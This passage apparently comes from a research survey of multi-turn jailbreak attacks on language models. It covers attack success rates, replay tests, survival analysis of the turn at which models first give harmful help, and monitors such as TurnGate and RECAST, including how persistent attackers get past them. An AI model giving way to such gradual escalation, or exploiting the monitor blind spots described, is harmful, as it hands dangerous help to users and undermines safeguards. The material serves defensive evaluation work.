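| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Extra tries explain much of the success of some attacks. ActorBreaker lost more than half its success rate on GPT-4o when it could no longer start again with a new approach, and Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9% on GPT-5. Crescendo and FITD, the two attacks that most clearly escalate step by step, each lost at most 8 points on any of the four models when tries were limited. Their high success rates therefore didn't depend on dozens of tries, though ten messages still give an attacker more chances than one.

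Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o even rose by 5 points under the tighter budget. A smaller budget can't help the same attack, so the rise presumably comes from random variation between runs or from the changed settings. Its size is a rough guide to how large a difference between two methods must be to mean anything.

The judges made the largest difference to FITD. When all three had to agree, its rate on GPT-4o with the original budget fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, and its rates on the other three models fell by 59 to 69 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute these drops to a permissive original judge. Many of the replies must have been borderline, since at least one of the other judges rejected them.

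This doesn't apply directly to the persistence experiment, because Li and colleagues used other goals and their own scoring rule there. They applied that rule to all three conditions, so a lenient judge would have raised the direct and persistence rates too, though perhaps not by the same amount. If escalation tends to draw half-answers, while direct requests tend to draw either refusals or full answers, a lenient judge would exaggerate the gap. Having three judges rescore the same conversations would show how much of the gap comes from lenient scoring.

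Under equal conditions, with ten messages and three judges, the attacks' success rates still ranged from 17.6% to 67.3% on GPT-4o and from 7.6% to 25.2% on GPT-5. Crescendo and FITD both escalate gradually, but Crescendo succeeded almost four times as often on GPT-4o, so gradual escalation alone is not enough for a high success rate. When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between attacks, the part that writes the messages made the most difference, and the rules for retrying and changing course mattered less.

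They also compared repeating one general strategy in fresh runs with working through a list of different strategies. Over enough runs, the two had about the same success rate. Some of the success that researchers credit to variety could therefore come from more fresh runs, and comparing methods at equal numbers of runs would show whether it does. The main results have no single-turn condition, so they can explain differences between multi-turn attacks, but not the gap between a conversation and an outright request.

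### How much of a successful conversation is necessary

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues, a group that included two of the same researchers, measured how much of the build-up they could remove from successful conversations without losing that success. They deleted the earliest user messages and sent the remaining ones, word for word, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies.

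Let v be the score that the judge gave the original conversation at its final turn, and v_k the score after a replay of only the last k messages. The effective horizon H is the smallest k for which

v_k ≥ v − ε,

where ε is the loss of score that the researchers are willing to accept. Dividing H by the number of messages in the original conversation gives the share that was enough. If the last two messages of a five-turn conversation recover the result, for instance, H is 2 and the share is 0.4.

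The researchers tested this on 200 harmful goals with two automated attacks, X-Teaming and TROJail, each limited to five turns. In successful conversations of three or more turns, the average share of messages was around 0.5 to 0.6. Few X-Teaming conversations had succeeded at the fifth turn, so the researchers repeated the test with 1,500 goals and got 111 such conversations, with an average share of 0.51, or between two and three of the five messages.

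The two-turn conversations are especially informative because their share can only be 0.5 or 1. The averages were 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases. Counting these cases as multi-turn successes accurately describes how the attacker got there, but it doesn't show that the model would have refused the last message without the first.

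In the longer conversations, the last message alone was often not enough, so some history seems to matter. Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that, on several models, the last message worked much less often without its history. But the replays don't show what the remaining history contributes, because the last three messages of a five-turn conversation may still escalate, and Wei and colleagues didn't reorder them or replace them with other text.

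The measure probably makes conversations look somewhat more compressible than they are. It uses the shortest successful replay from several lengths tested, so if the target model's replies vary from run to run, a short version will sometimes succeed by luck. Repeating each replay and requiring most repeats to succeed would reduce this problem.

Also, even if an attack still works with a message removed, the attacker may have needed that message originally. In both attacks, the attacker writes each message after reading the model's earlier replies, so the reply to a message that later proved unnecessary may have helped the attacker decide what to ask next. Wei and colleagues make this point themselves. An attacker can therefore need five turns to find an attack that works, even if repeating it takes only two or three.

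## From October 2025: measuring at which turn a model first gives way

From October 2025, several groups studied when language models fail during a conversation. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how long patients stay well before a relapse, or simpler turn-by-turn measures. An attack success rate doesn't show the turn at which each failure happened. That turn is useful evidence about escalation, because repeated asking and a gradual build-up should produce failures at different points in a conversation.

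### Hazard, survival and censoring

Let T be the first harmful turn. The hazard at turn t is the chance that a conversation fails at that turn, given that it has not failed before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

The survival curve S(t) gives the share of conversations that have no failure up to and including turn t. To get past turn t, a conversation has to get past every turn up to that point, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

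Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations of five turns each, with these results:

| Turn | Conversations with no failure so far | First failures at this turn | Hazard | Survival after this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 95 | 10 | 10.5% | 85% |
| 4 | 85 | 20 | 23.5% | 65% |
| 5 | 65 | 15 | 23.1% | 50% |

The attack success rate is 50%, but a tester who sent only the first message of each conversation would record 0%. The hazard barely changes between turns 4 and 5. The number of failures drops from 20 to 15 mostly because fewer conversations are left to fail, so the drop is not evidence of a recovery.

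Another model might also fail in 50 of 100 conversations, but always at turn 2. The attack success rate would be the same, although an attacker would need much less effort. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that distinguishes such cases, called restricted mean jailbreak discovery. It is the sum of the shares that have failed by each step of the budget. For the model in the table it is 0 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.50 = 1.05, and for the model that always fails at turn 2 it is 2.0. A higher number means that failures come earlier, more often, or both. Their study is about AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and it counts attack plans tried instead of turns. A plan that works in two turns therefore counts the same as one that takes ten.

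Statisticians would call 50 of the conversations censored, because testing stopped before the model gave way. In a longer conversation, it might have given way at turn 6 or never. When Wei and colleagues gave unsuccessful X-Teaming attacks up to five more turns, some succeeded.

Censoring matters more when conversations differ in length. Suppose 25 of the 65 conversations that got past turn 4 had ended there, and 9 of the remaining 40 failed at turn 5. Counting the 25 as safe gives a failure rate of 44%, and leaving them out gives 59%. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each conversation for as long as it lasts. The hazard at turn 5 is 9/40, or 22.5%, and survival is 0.65 × 0.775, or about 50%, close to the result with all 100 conversations. This works only if the conversations that ended early would have failed about as often as those that continued. If a filter ends conversations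 because they look dangerous, the estimated survival will be too high.

Small hazards can also add up. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-turn safety, points out that the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each turn. For twenty turns at 2% each, that chance is at most 40%. This upper bound doesn't show that the risk accumulates, since the unsafe replies could all fall in the same few conversations. The product formula also gives a lower bound. If the hazard never drops below 2%, at least 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, of twenty-turn conversations will contain an unsafe reply.

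### What a rising or falling hazard means

If a user only repeats a request and each try has the same independent chance of success, the hazard is the same at every turn. Real goals differ in difficulty, which makes the overall hazard fall. Suppose half of the goals have a 40% chance of success at every turn and the other half never succeed. The overall hazard is 20% at turn 1, 15% at turn 2 and about 11% at turn 3. It falls because the easy goals drop out as they succeed, not because the model has become more cautious.

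The extended X-Teaming conversations seem to fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna gave harmful help with 13.8% of goals in the first five turns, and with about 10% of the remaining goals in the next five. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the figures were 46.5% and about 15%. The goals left after five turns were presumably harder, so the lower rates don't show that the models became warier.

A mixture of easy and hard goals can't produce a rising hazard if each goal's chance of success stays the same from turn to turn. So a rise means something changed during the conversations, which counts against plain repetition as the whole explanation. But gradual escalation changes the requests by design, and the hazard at turn 1 may be zero because nobody has asked for anything harmful yet. To attribute the rise to the build-up, a tester would also have to send the turn-4 request at turn 1, as Kumarappan and Mujoo did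 with the last messages of their scripts.

Harmful goals differ in difficulty, so Talokar and colleagues give each one its own baseline hazard and estimate how much a factor such as the language of the attack raises or lowers it. The same method could compare escalation with repetition goal by goal, although they didn't use it for that.

### Wrong answers under pressure

In *Time-to-Inconsistency* (October 2025), Li, Krishnan and Padman used survival analysis to study when nine models first gave a wrong answer. They used a benchmark of 700 questions on 39 subjects and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. They then pressured the model with up to eight follow-up messages, for instance by expressing doubt or claiming expertise. Conversations with no wrong answer by turn 8 were treated as censored. None of the messages asked for harmful help, so the study's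 failure rates don't measure how soon a model would give it.

The researchers found that the hazard was higher when a message differed sharply in meaning from the one before. For GPT-4o, a one-unit increase in their measure of this difference multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. This figure is an average over the conversation, and their checks showed that the effect varied from turn to turn. A larger total change in meaning over a conversation was associated with a lower hazard, and they conclude that gradual drift protects a model.

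If the same were true of harmful requests, it would count against the claim that gradual escalation wears down refusals. But there are good reasons to doubt the finding even for wrong answers. The paper also reports that its high-risk group, the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with more than 7.8 for the low-risk group, so more drift went with earlier failure. Longer conversations also accumulate more drift whatever the cause, which could bias any model that summarises drift over a whole conversation.

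The abrupt changes are hard to interpret too. All the follow-ups came from eight fixed templates, some of which suggested a specific wrong answer. The drift measure may partly reflect which template came next, and the analysis didn't control for that.

Li, Krishnan and Padman also turned their model into a warning system. At each turn it estimates the chance of failure in the next two turns, which is

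1 − S(t + 2) / S(t).

In the example of 100 conversations, this chance is 1 − 50/85, or about 41%, after turn 3. In a test on 140 conversations, 88 failed, and the system gave a warning before the failure in 76% of those, with a median lead time of two turns. It also gave a warning in 19% of the 52 that didn't fail. A simpler system that only tracked abrupt changes of meaning did worse, giving a warning before 62% of the failures and in 32% of the conversations that didn't fail.

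That result is promising, but nearly two-thirds of these conversations failed, and all of them put the model under pressure. If only 1% of a service's conversations would fail and the two rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the conversations with warnings would be ones that fail. The rates might well be better in ordinary conversations, but the study had none. It is also unclear how the researchers chose the 140 conversations. They say they held out a fifth of the data, but 36,951 turns in conversations this short should give a test set of at least 800 conversations.

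### Any turn or only the last

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, measured harmful replies at every turn. They trained two small models that accept images, with three and seven billion parameters, to stay safe over conversations of up to ten turns. They tested each model on a benchmark of 3,227 conversations before and after the training, with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

| Target model | Unsafe at any turn | Failed at the last turn | Estimated survival through turn 8 |
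|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 82.1% | 55.7% | 6.0% |
| 3B, after training | 32.2% | 2.6% | 67.7% |
| 7B, before training | 67.9% | 44.3% | 12.9% |
| 7B, after training | 28.2% | 3.4% | 71.2% |

The training reduced the 3B model's failures by 95% if only the last turn is judged, but by 61% if an unsafe reply at any turn counts as a failure. After the training, almost a third of the conversations still contained an unsafe reply, usually before the last turn, and a later refusal doesn't take back harmful instructions the model has already given.

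About 18% of the untrained 3B model's conversations had no unsafe reply, yet its estimated survival through turn 8 is 6%. Both figures can be right because the conversations averaged just over six turns, and many ended too early to test the model at turn 8. The estimate corrects for this by assuming that short conversations would have gone on to fail like the longer ones. That assumption is doubtful here because Hu and colleagues say that longer conversations in their test also brought stronger attacks. The two measures may also use different cut-offs for an unsafe reply.

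The judge scored replies from −3 to 3, and a conversation failed at the first score below 2, which is an unusual cut-off for survival. A bare refusal scores 0 because it offers the user no alternative, so a refusal can count as a safety failure in the survival curve.

Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. If only negative scores count as failure, meaning replies with at least some harmful content, survival through ten turns is 9% before training and 80% after. With their own cut-off, it is 4% and 71%. If anything short of a perfect 3 counts as failure, it is 2% and 42%. The improvement is large in every case, but the trained model's survival nearly halves between the most lenient cut-off and the strictest.

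### When each request is worse than the last

A model's replies can become less safe from turn to turn even when it applies the same standard throughout, and this can be mistaken for a weakening of that standard. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in Japanese on 2,345 conversations about medical ethics. Each conversation had three user messages, prepared in advance. Two language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score was about 9.5 at the first turn, 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third.

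Liu and colleagues interpret the decline as safety boundaries gradually eroding. But the scripts typically started with a harmless question and ended with an openly harmful one, so later requests were also more harmful. A model that judged every message in isolation could produce the same decline, and the researchers didn't check this by sending the third message by itself.

They had tested the original harmful questions as single requests, but on five models instead of all 22, and they kept a question if at least two of the five refused it. Up to three could have answered it, so the single requests don't provide a baseline near zero, unlike AdvBench, which does for many models.

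Medians also can't show how many conversations failed. The paper counts a score of 1 or 2 as a successful jailbreak, and the median reply at the third turn was still well above that. To get a survival curve, Liu and colleagues would need to count how many conversations first scored 2 or lower at each turn. They do report survival through turn 3, the share of conversations in which all three replies scored above 2. It was over 85% for most commercial models, but only 14% to 36% for the six medical models.

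Every model received the same messages, which makes the differences between models easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 at all three turns, while several models specialised in medicine fell below 4 by the third, so escalating requests don't lower every model's scores. It is still unknown whether the models whose scores fell would have done any better if they had been asked the harmful question at the start.

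A fixed script doesn't change after a refusal, however, so if a model refuses at turn 2, the hazard at turn 3 will be lower than it would be with a person who could adapt. When the attacker is a program that adapts, a model may fail later either because it is more resistant or because the program spent more turns on harmless preliminaries.

### Sudden failure or slow erosion

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that failure doesn't have to be gradual. They used an attack called STAR, which gives the model a role and revises its messages in response to the model's replies. On Llama 3 8B, they measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed in a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. The value was 2.35 for the outright request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second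 and slightly below zero after the third. About 94% of the total fall had happened by the end of the first turn.

This fits the idea of an abrupt change, but it doesn't measure when the model first gave harmful help. The 2.35 and the 0.13 also belong to different messages, since the attack never opens with the outright request. A mild opening gives the model no apparent reason to refuse, so the value should be low. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless conversations have low values too, so the early drop may show only that the opening looked harmless. To show a sudden loss of safety, they would need to insert the same harmful request after each turn and see when the model stopped refusing it.

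The tests that kept the last request the same and changed the earlier turns are more informative. Shuffling those turns made the model less likely to comply, as did inserting a refusal, especially late in the conversation. Like the ordering experiments on older models, these results are evidence that the history affects the outcome. They also mean that a refusal at one turn can lower the hazard at later ones. STAR normally replaced refusals in the history with harmless text, so any hazards measured with it would apply to an attacker who can edit the history.

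The history didn't account for most of the attack's success, though. When the researchers removed it and left only repeated single messages, the success rate on Llama 3 8B fell by 25.5%, from 94%. Whether the 25.5% is in percentage points or a proportion, the attack still succeeded on roughly 70% of the goals. The wording of the messages and the extra tries must explain much of that remaining success.

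### Conversations of one, three, five and seven turns

In October 2026, *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. The failures it counted go beyond harmful help, since they include manipulating or controlling the user as well as encouraging self-harm. A language model played a user who pressured the companion and responded to what it said. For each of 1,300 prepared settings, the researchers generated separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns.

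The average rate of unsafe conversations rose from 9.80% at one turn to 28.14% at seven. It rose for every model, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna (from 1.24% to 5.39%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (from 3.49% to 8.12%). Most of the increase came early, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash and one other model the rate fell slightly between five turns and seven.

Each of these four averages comes from a different set of conversations, so together they don't form a cumulative failure curve. Liao and colleagues also report when the first unsafe reply occurred in the seven-turn conversations that failed: at turn 1 in 16.42% of them, after turn 3 in 43.56%, and at turn 6 or 7 in 15.92%. Multiplying these shares by the overall failure rate of 28.14% gives an approximate curve for the seven-turn conversations alone. The last two columns of the table show the result, which is not from the paper.

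| Turn | Unsafe, in separate conversations of this length | Unsafe by this turn, in seven-turn conversations | Average hazard per turn since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 15.9% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 23.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 28.1% | 3.0% |

The one-turn conversations failed about twice as often as the first turns of the seven-turn ones. The simulated user may have got to the point faster when it had only one message. The judge may also have been less likely to cite a mild first reply when worse ones followed. Either way, the rise from 9.8% to 28.1% understates how much failure accumulated within a seven-turn conversation.

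The hazard rises a little at turns 2 and 3 and then falls. More turns expose more failures, but the later turns are no more dangerous than the first for a conversation that has reached them without a failure. The decline could come from easy settings and weak models failing early, since the figures pool ten models with very different rates. A separate curve for each model would remove part of that effect. The result gives little support to the idea that safety erodes faster and faster over seven turns.

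Hu and colleagues also found an uneven pattern when they tested their 3B model on an outside benchmark, SafeMT. Before their training, attacks succeeded in 25.6% of two-turn conversations, 41.9% of four-turn ones, 38.4% of six-turn ones and 33.5% of eight-turn ones. Extra turns alone can't explain the fall after four turns, so the conversations of different lengths must have differed in other ways.

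Liao and colleagues excluded conversations that ended early because the safety filter on the model playing the user interrupted them, and these may well have been among the most harmful. With survival analysis, they could have kept the turns before each interruption, but they would still have had to assume that the interruptions were unrelated to the risk of failure.

### Help that arrives in pieces

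All these measures need a rule for when a reply counts as a failure. Suppose a judge scored five replies at 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would move the first harmful turn from the fourth to the fifth. If the model had given a fifth of the necessary information in each reply, none might reach either threshold, and the conversation would count as surviving even though the user had received all the information.

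*TAF-MED* (2026) tests eight models in three-turn conversations with users who say they intend to treat themselves. It labels replies as safe, unsafe or, in between, "leaky", and tracks how often a leaky reply leads to an unsafe one later. It also distinguishes conversations with any unsafe reply from those that show a model giving way, in which the first reply was safe and a later one was unsafe.

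That distinction makes models harder to compare, because each model's rate covers only the scenarios it handled safely at first. A model that fails most of the difficult scenarios immediately has mainly easy ones left, so it may appear steadier than a model that stayed safe for longer. *TAF-MED* therefore reports the number of eligible conversations with each rate. Its turn-by-turn rates also differ slightly from ordinary hazards, because they include only conversations in which every earlier reply was fully safe, while a hazard also includes those with leaky replies but no unsafe ones so far.

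Talokar and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the agent has completed every step of a harmful plan, so completing four steps out of five doesn't count. Counting the first completed step instead would put the agent's failure much earlier, often at a step that is harmless by itself. Neither method identifies the harm-enabling turn, when the conversation as a whole first gives the user enough to carry out the harmful act.

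## From May 2026: measuring whether the assistant stopped in time

When each request is only a small step from the last, it may not be clear which message to refuse. A monitor (a program that watches a conversation and can block the assistant's replies) may therefore react only after the assistant has given the harmful help. A test that gives one verdict on the finished conversation can't detect this delay, because a monitor that reacts one turn too late scores the same as one that reacts in time.

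To test timing, an experimenter has to label the turn by which the assistant must stop, and give credit only for stopping by then. The experimenter also has to count needless stops in harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones. Otherwise, a monitor could get a perfect score by blocking anyone who mentions chemistry. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with all of these parts.

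### One monitor, four rates

Suppose a monitor stops all 50 harmful conversations in a test: 20 before the harm-enabling turn, 15 at it and 15 after it. It also stops 12 of 100 matched benign conversations.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 / 50 | 100% |
| Timely stops | (20 + 15) / 50 | 70% |
| Exact stops | 15 / 50 | 30% |
| Needless stops | 12 / 100 | 12% |

The detection rate hides 15 conversations in which the user already had enough to do harm when the monitor stepped in.

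Whether the 20 early stops are errors is debatable. They prevented the harm, and a user with a harmful goal has no claim to the rest of the answers. But an escalating conversation may look just like a harmless one at that point, so a monitor that stops early will probably stop harmless users too. The benign conversations already measure how often that happens, so penalising early stops in the harmful ones partly counts the same problem twice. The rates of timely and needless stops are probably the most useful measures for a developer choosing a monitor.

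### The harm-enabling turn

Shen and colleagues define the harm-enabling turn t\* as the smallest t for which

Suff(x_t, g) = 1.

Here g is the harmful goal, and x_t contains the conversation so far, the user's latest request and the reply that the assistant is about to give. Suff is 1 if x_t contains enough information for a capable person to achieve g, and 0 otherwise. If Suff is never 1, t\* is infinite, as it is for every benign conversation.

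The turn at which the user has enough to act on can differ from the first harmful turn. Several replies can together give the user enough even if a judge would find none of them harmful on its own. The first harmful turn can also come earlier, when a reply breaks a safety rule but doesn't give the user enough to act on.

The definition depends on what the "capable person" already knows. A trained chemist needs less help from the assistant than a beginner does, so the same conversation can become sufficient earlier for the chemist. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their labels as empirical estimates that also depend on the choice of judge.

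### Why the monitor reads the reply

Their monitor, TurnGate, checks each of the assistant's replies before the user sees it. It evaluates the reply together with the rest of the conversation, without being given the user's goal, and either delivers the reply or replaces it with a refusal.

Reading the reply matters because the same series of questions can be safe or dangerous depending on the answers. If the assistant keeps to generalities, the user may never get enough detail to act on. A monitor given only the questions has to predict how much the assistant will reveal.

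Some independent evidence suggests that an attack is hard to detect from the questions alone. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on the user's messages from 149 successful Crescendo conversations and 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. One detector, GradSafe, computes the target model's gradients, which show how its parameters would have to change to make it more likely to comply with a message, and compares them with the gradients that openly harmful requests produce.

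A useful detector should, much more than half the time, give a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. GradSafe did so about 50% of the time when it scored one message at a time, and 31% when it scored three together, so with three messages it usually rated the attackers' messages as less harmful than ordinary ones. Llama Guard did worse, at about 15% with three messages, though its developers designed it to read replies as well.

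Sheta and colleagues didn't test either detector with the replies included, so they haven't shown that including them would solve the problem. They also give a reason to intervene before the assistant writes anything. If the assistant can run code or call other software, a single reply can set off actions that nobody can undo.

### How the dataset was built

Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset from 400 harmful and 400 benign starting prompts, split equally between chemistry and cybersecurity. The prompts come from an existing collection in which harmful requests have benign counterparts that use similar technical terms.

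For each harmful prompt, an attacking program called CKA-Agent sent the assistant a series of harmless-looking questions, choosing new ones based on the answers. After every turn, a language model judged whether the conversation contained enough to achieve the goal. If it did, the program stopped and recorded that turn as t\*. The program also ran on the benign prompts until it had a full answer. Running 20 conversations per prompt gave 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations.

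A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked whether each harmful conversation was sufficient at the labelled turn and insufficient one turn earlier. The researchers resolved any disagreements but don't report how many there were.

The benign labels are less reliable because they depend on whether the opening prompt was benign, regardless of what the assistant said later. Some conversations labeled benign could therefore contain information that would help someone do harm. Stopping one of them would count as needless even if a careful reviewer would have approved the stop.

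The harmful conversations also end at the labelled turn, so the test on recorded conversations can show that a monitor failed to stop by then, but not whether it would have stopped one turn later or never. In the example of 50 conversations, the 15 late stops would all count as misses.

### Training TurnGate

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the first stage of training, the researchers split each conversation into turns, labelled each turn "pass" or "block" according to t\*, and trained the model to predict the labels.

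The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. TurnGate earned reward for passing replies before t\* and for blocking at t\*. It lost reward for passing at t\*, blocking early or blocking anything in a benign conversation. The penalty for an early block could shrink as the block came closer to t\*.

For scoring, the researchers combine safety on the harmful conversations with usefulness on the benign ones. In the version they used to select models, a stop at t\* earns 1, a miss earns 0, and an early stop at turn η earns η/t\*, so stopping at turn 2 when t\* is 4 earns half a point. If B is the share of benign conversations that the monitor leaves alone and H is the average score on harmful ones, the overall score is

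F1 = 2BH / (B + H).

This average is low if either H or B is low. In the example of 50 conversations, suppose the early stops came halfway to t\* on average. Then H = 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.50, B = 0.88, and F1 is about 0.64.

### Results on recorded conversations

In the table, a stop is timely if it came at or before the harm-enabling turn. The first three rows are for the same small model, trained in different ways.

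| Monitor | Timely stops | Exact stops | Missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 82.3% | 41.4% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 62.1% | 34.3% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Trained on whole-conversation labels | 91.1% | 28.2% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reading requests only | 58.8% | 29.2% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading requests and replies | 21.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
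| GPT-OSS-120B, inferring the user's intention | 95.5% | 31.7% | 4.5% | 97.7% |
| Qwen Guard | 21.2% | 12.0% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B has the best results outside the last column, but that column shows it also stopped nearly every benign conversation. Llama Guard let almost everything through, even though it received the whole conversation and the candidate reply.

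TurnGate has the best combined score, 0.70, compared with 0.61 before reinforcement learning and 0.57 for the version trained on whole-conversation labels. That last version stopped more harmful conversations in time than TurnGate did, but it also needlessly stopped more than twice as many benign ones. Turn-level labels do seem to help a monitor wait until there is a reason to act.

Reinforcement learning improved TurnGate mostly by making it stop harmful conversations sooner, with hardly any more needless stops. Misses fell by about 20 points, while early stops rose by 13 and exact stops by only 7. In the final version, early stops came on average a little under halfway to the harm-enabling turn. Shen and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate decisions about the turn, which is only partly right.

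The results don't show how much TurnGate gains from reading replies, because the comparison doesn't include a version trained only on requests. GPT-5.2 missed far more when it could read the replies, but the two set-ups used different instructions. In one, it had to judge whether the current exchange was harmful, and in the other, whether the user's requests together were leading towards a harmful goal. That difference seems to have mattered more than access to the replies.

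The researchers held back 15% of the starting prompts for testing, 60 harmful and 60 benign, with up to 20 conversations each. Conversations from the same prompt probably resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of conversations. If all the conversations from each prompt had the same outcome, the margin of error on TurnGate's needless-stop rate would be about 9 points either way.

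TurnGate performed much worse on subjects it was not trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 11.8% of the harmful chemistry conversations, but a version trained only on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of them and stopped 26.1% of the benign ones. On harmful cybersecurity conversations, the miss rate rose from 20.8% for the version trained on cybersecurity to 50.3% for the version trained only on chemistry. The researchers call the loss moderate, but that seems to understate it, since the monitor missed 2.4 to 3.5 times as many attacks. A general-purpose assistant would face many subjects that TurnGate was not trained on.

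### When the attacker can react

The recorded conversations took place without TurnGate, so they can't show what a user would do after a refusal. Shen and colleagues also ran the attacking program against an assistant with TurnGate switched on. When TurnGate blocked it, the program could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

Against TurnGate, the attack succeeded on 26% of the goals with one round of five attempts and on just under 68% with five rounds. Intention Analysis, which asks a model to infer the user's purpose, let through about 77% with five rounds, and Qwen Guard did little better than no defence. TurnGate delays persistent attackers but doesn't stop most of them. A developer who relied on its 82% rate of timely stops on recorded conversations would greatly overestimate how well it performs against someone who keeps trying.

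The attacking program in this test had also generated TurnGate's training data, which should have made its conversations easier for TurnGate to recognise. The gains were smaller with a different attack and a different subject.

### Forecasting the failure

TurnGate tries to stop a conversation at the harm-enabling turn. RECAST, a system from July 2026, tries to predict the failure before it happens. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, trained it to estimate after each turn whether the first unsafe reply will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. It converts each exchange into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, combines the recent exchanges with relevant earlier ones, and tracks how the combination changes. Its risk score is

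R_t = 1 − P(no failure within the next three turns),

and it gives a warning when the score passes a threshold. This is the same kind of forecast that a survival curve provides, but it draws on the content of the particular conversation.

RECAST warned before 88.3% of the failures, with a mean lead time of 2.41 turns, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of benign conversations. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.4% for misinformation and hate to 24.6% for privacy violations. A simpler forecasting model of the same size predicted almost as many failures, 87.4%, but raised false alarms in 17.9% of benign conversations, so RECAST's more elaborate design mainly reduces false alarms.

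The mean lead time covers only the failures that RECAST predicted, and a longer lead time isn't always better. A system that warned at the first turn of every conversation would have the longest possible lead time. When Lin and colleagues lowered the warning threshold from 0.7 to 0.3, the mean lead time rose from 2.07 to 3.32 turns, and false alarms rose from 9.8% to 18.6%. A mean above three turns implies that some warnings came when the correct forecast was still "no failure within three turns". Those warnings count as successes because a failure eventually followed.

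The lead time also depends on how the researchers prepared the data. They used a language model to add turns to short conversations, and in harmful conversations they put these turns before the failure. This kept RECAST from associating length with danger, but it also gave the system more turns to issue a warning. In conversations of eight turns or more, RECAST predicted 93.2% of failures and raised false alarms in 19.3% of benign conversations. In conversations of up to three turns, it predicted 79.4% of failures and raised false alarms in 5.3% of benign ones.

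Lin and colleagues also used RECAST to end live attacks when it gave a warning. Across four attacks and three target models, the average attack success rate fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. If RECAST had foreseen 88.3% of the failures here too, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. Unfamiliar attacks don't explain the whole gap, because the success rate of the two attacks represented in the training data still fell only from 62.2% to 36.6%. Short conversations don't explain the whole gap either, since foreseeing 79.4% of failures would have brought the average down to about 15%. Something about the live tests, which used other goals and new conversations, made the failures much harder to foresee.

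The same tests compared RECAST with three other kinds of safeguard. Without a safeguard, the ActorAttack method succeeded against Qwen2-7B 77.3% of the time. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which Lin and colleagues classify as tools for judging individual inputs and outputs, reduced the rate to 69.9% and 63.5%. Two methods that prompt a language model to assess intent or safety reduced it to 58.5% and 53.8%. THRD, which takes the conversation history into account, reduced it to 48.7%, and RECAST reduced it to 43.4%. Across all attacks and models, the average success rates with THRD and RECAST were nearly equal, at 45.7% and 45.9%.

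These results and Microsoft's account of giving its filters the whole conversation both favour safeguards that use the history. But supplying the history may not be enough, since Llama Guard received it in the TurnGate test and still missed nearly everything. Lin and colleagues also give no false-alarm rates for the rival safeguards, so readers can't tell how many harmless conversations each would have interrupted.

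### More refusals in later turns

*TRACE* describes a way to train the assistant itself, rather than a separate monitor, to assess the conversation before each reply. The assistant looks for signs of manipulation, weighs a harmless and a harmful reading of what the user wants, and gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It then chooses between a full answer, a cautious partial answer and a refusal.

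On Llama 3.1 8B, the training reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. The next best defence, STAIR, reduced it to 31.4%. The trained model still complied fully with 93.3% of harmless but sensitive requests, about the same as before the training, whereas STAIR complied with only 53.1%. However, both sets of sensitive requests contained only single prompts, so they don't measure needless refusals late in a harmless conversation.

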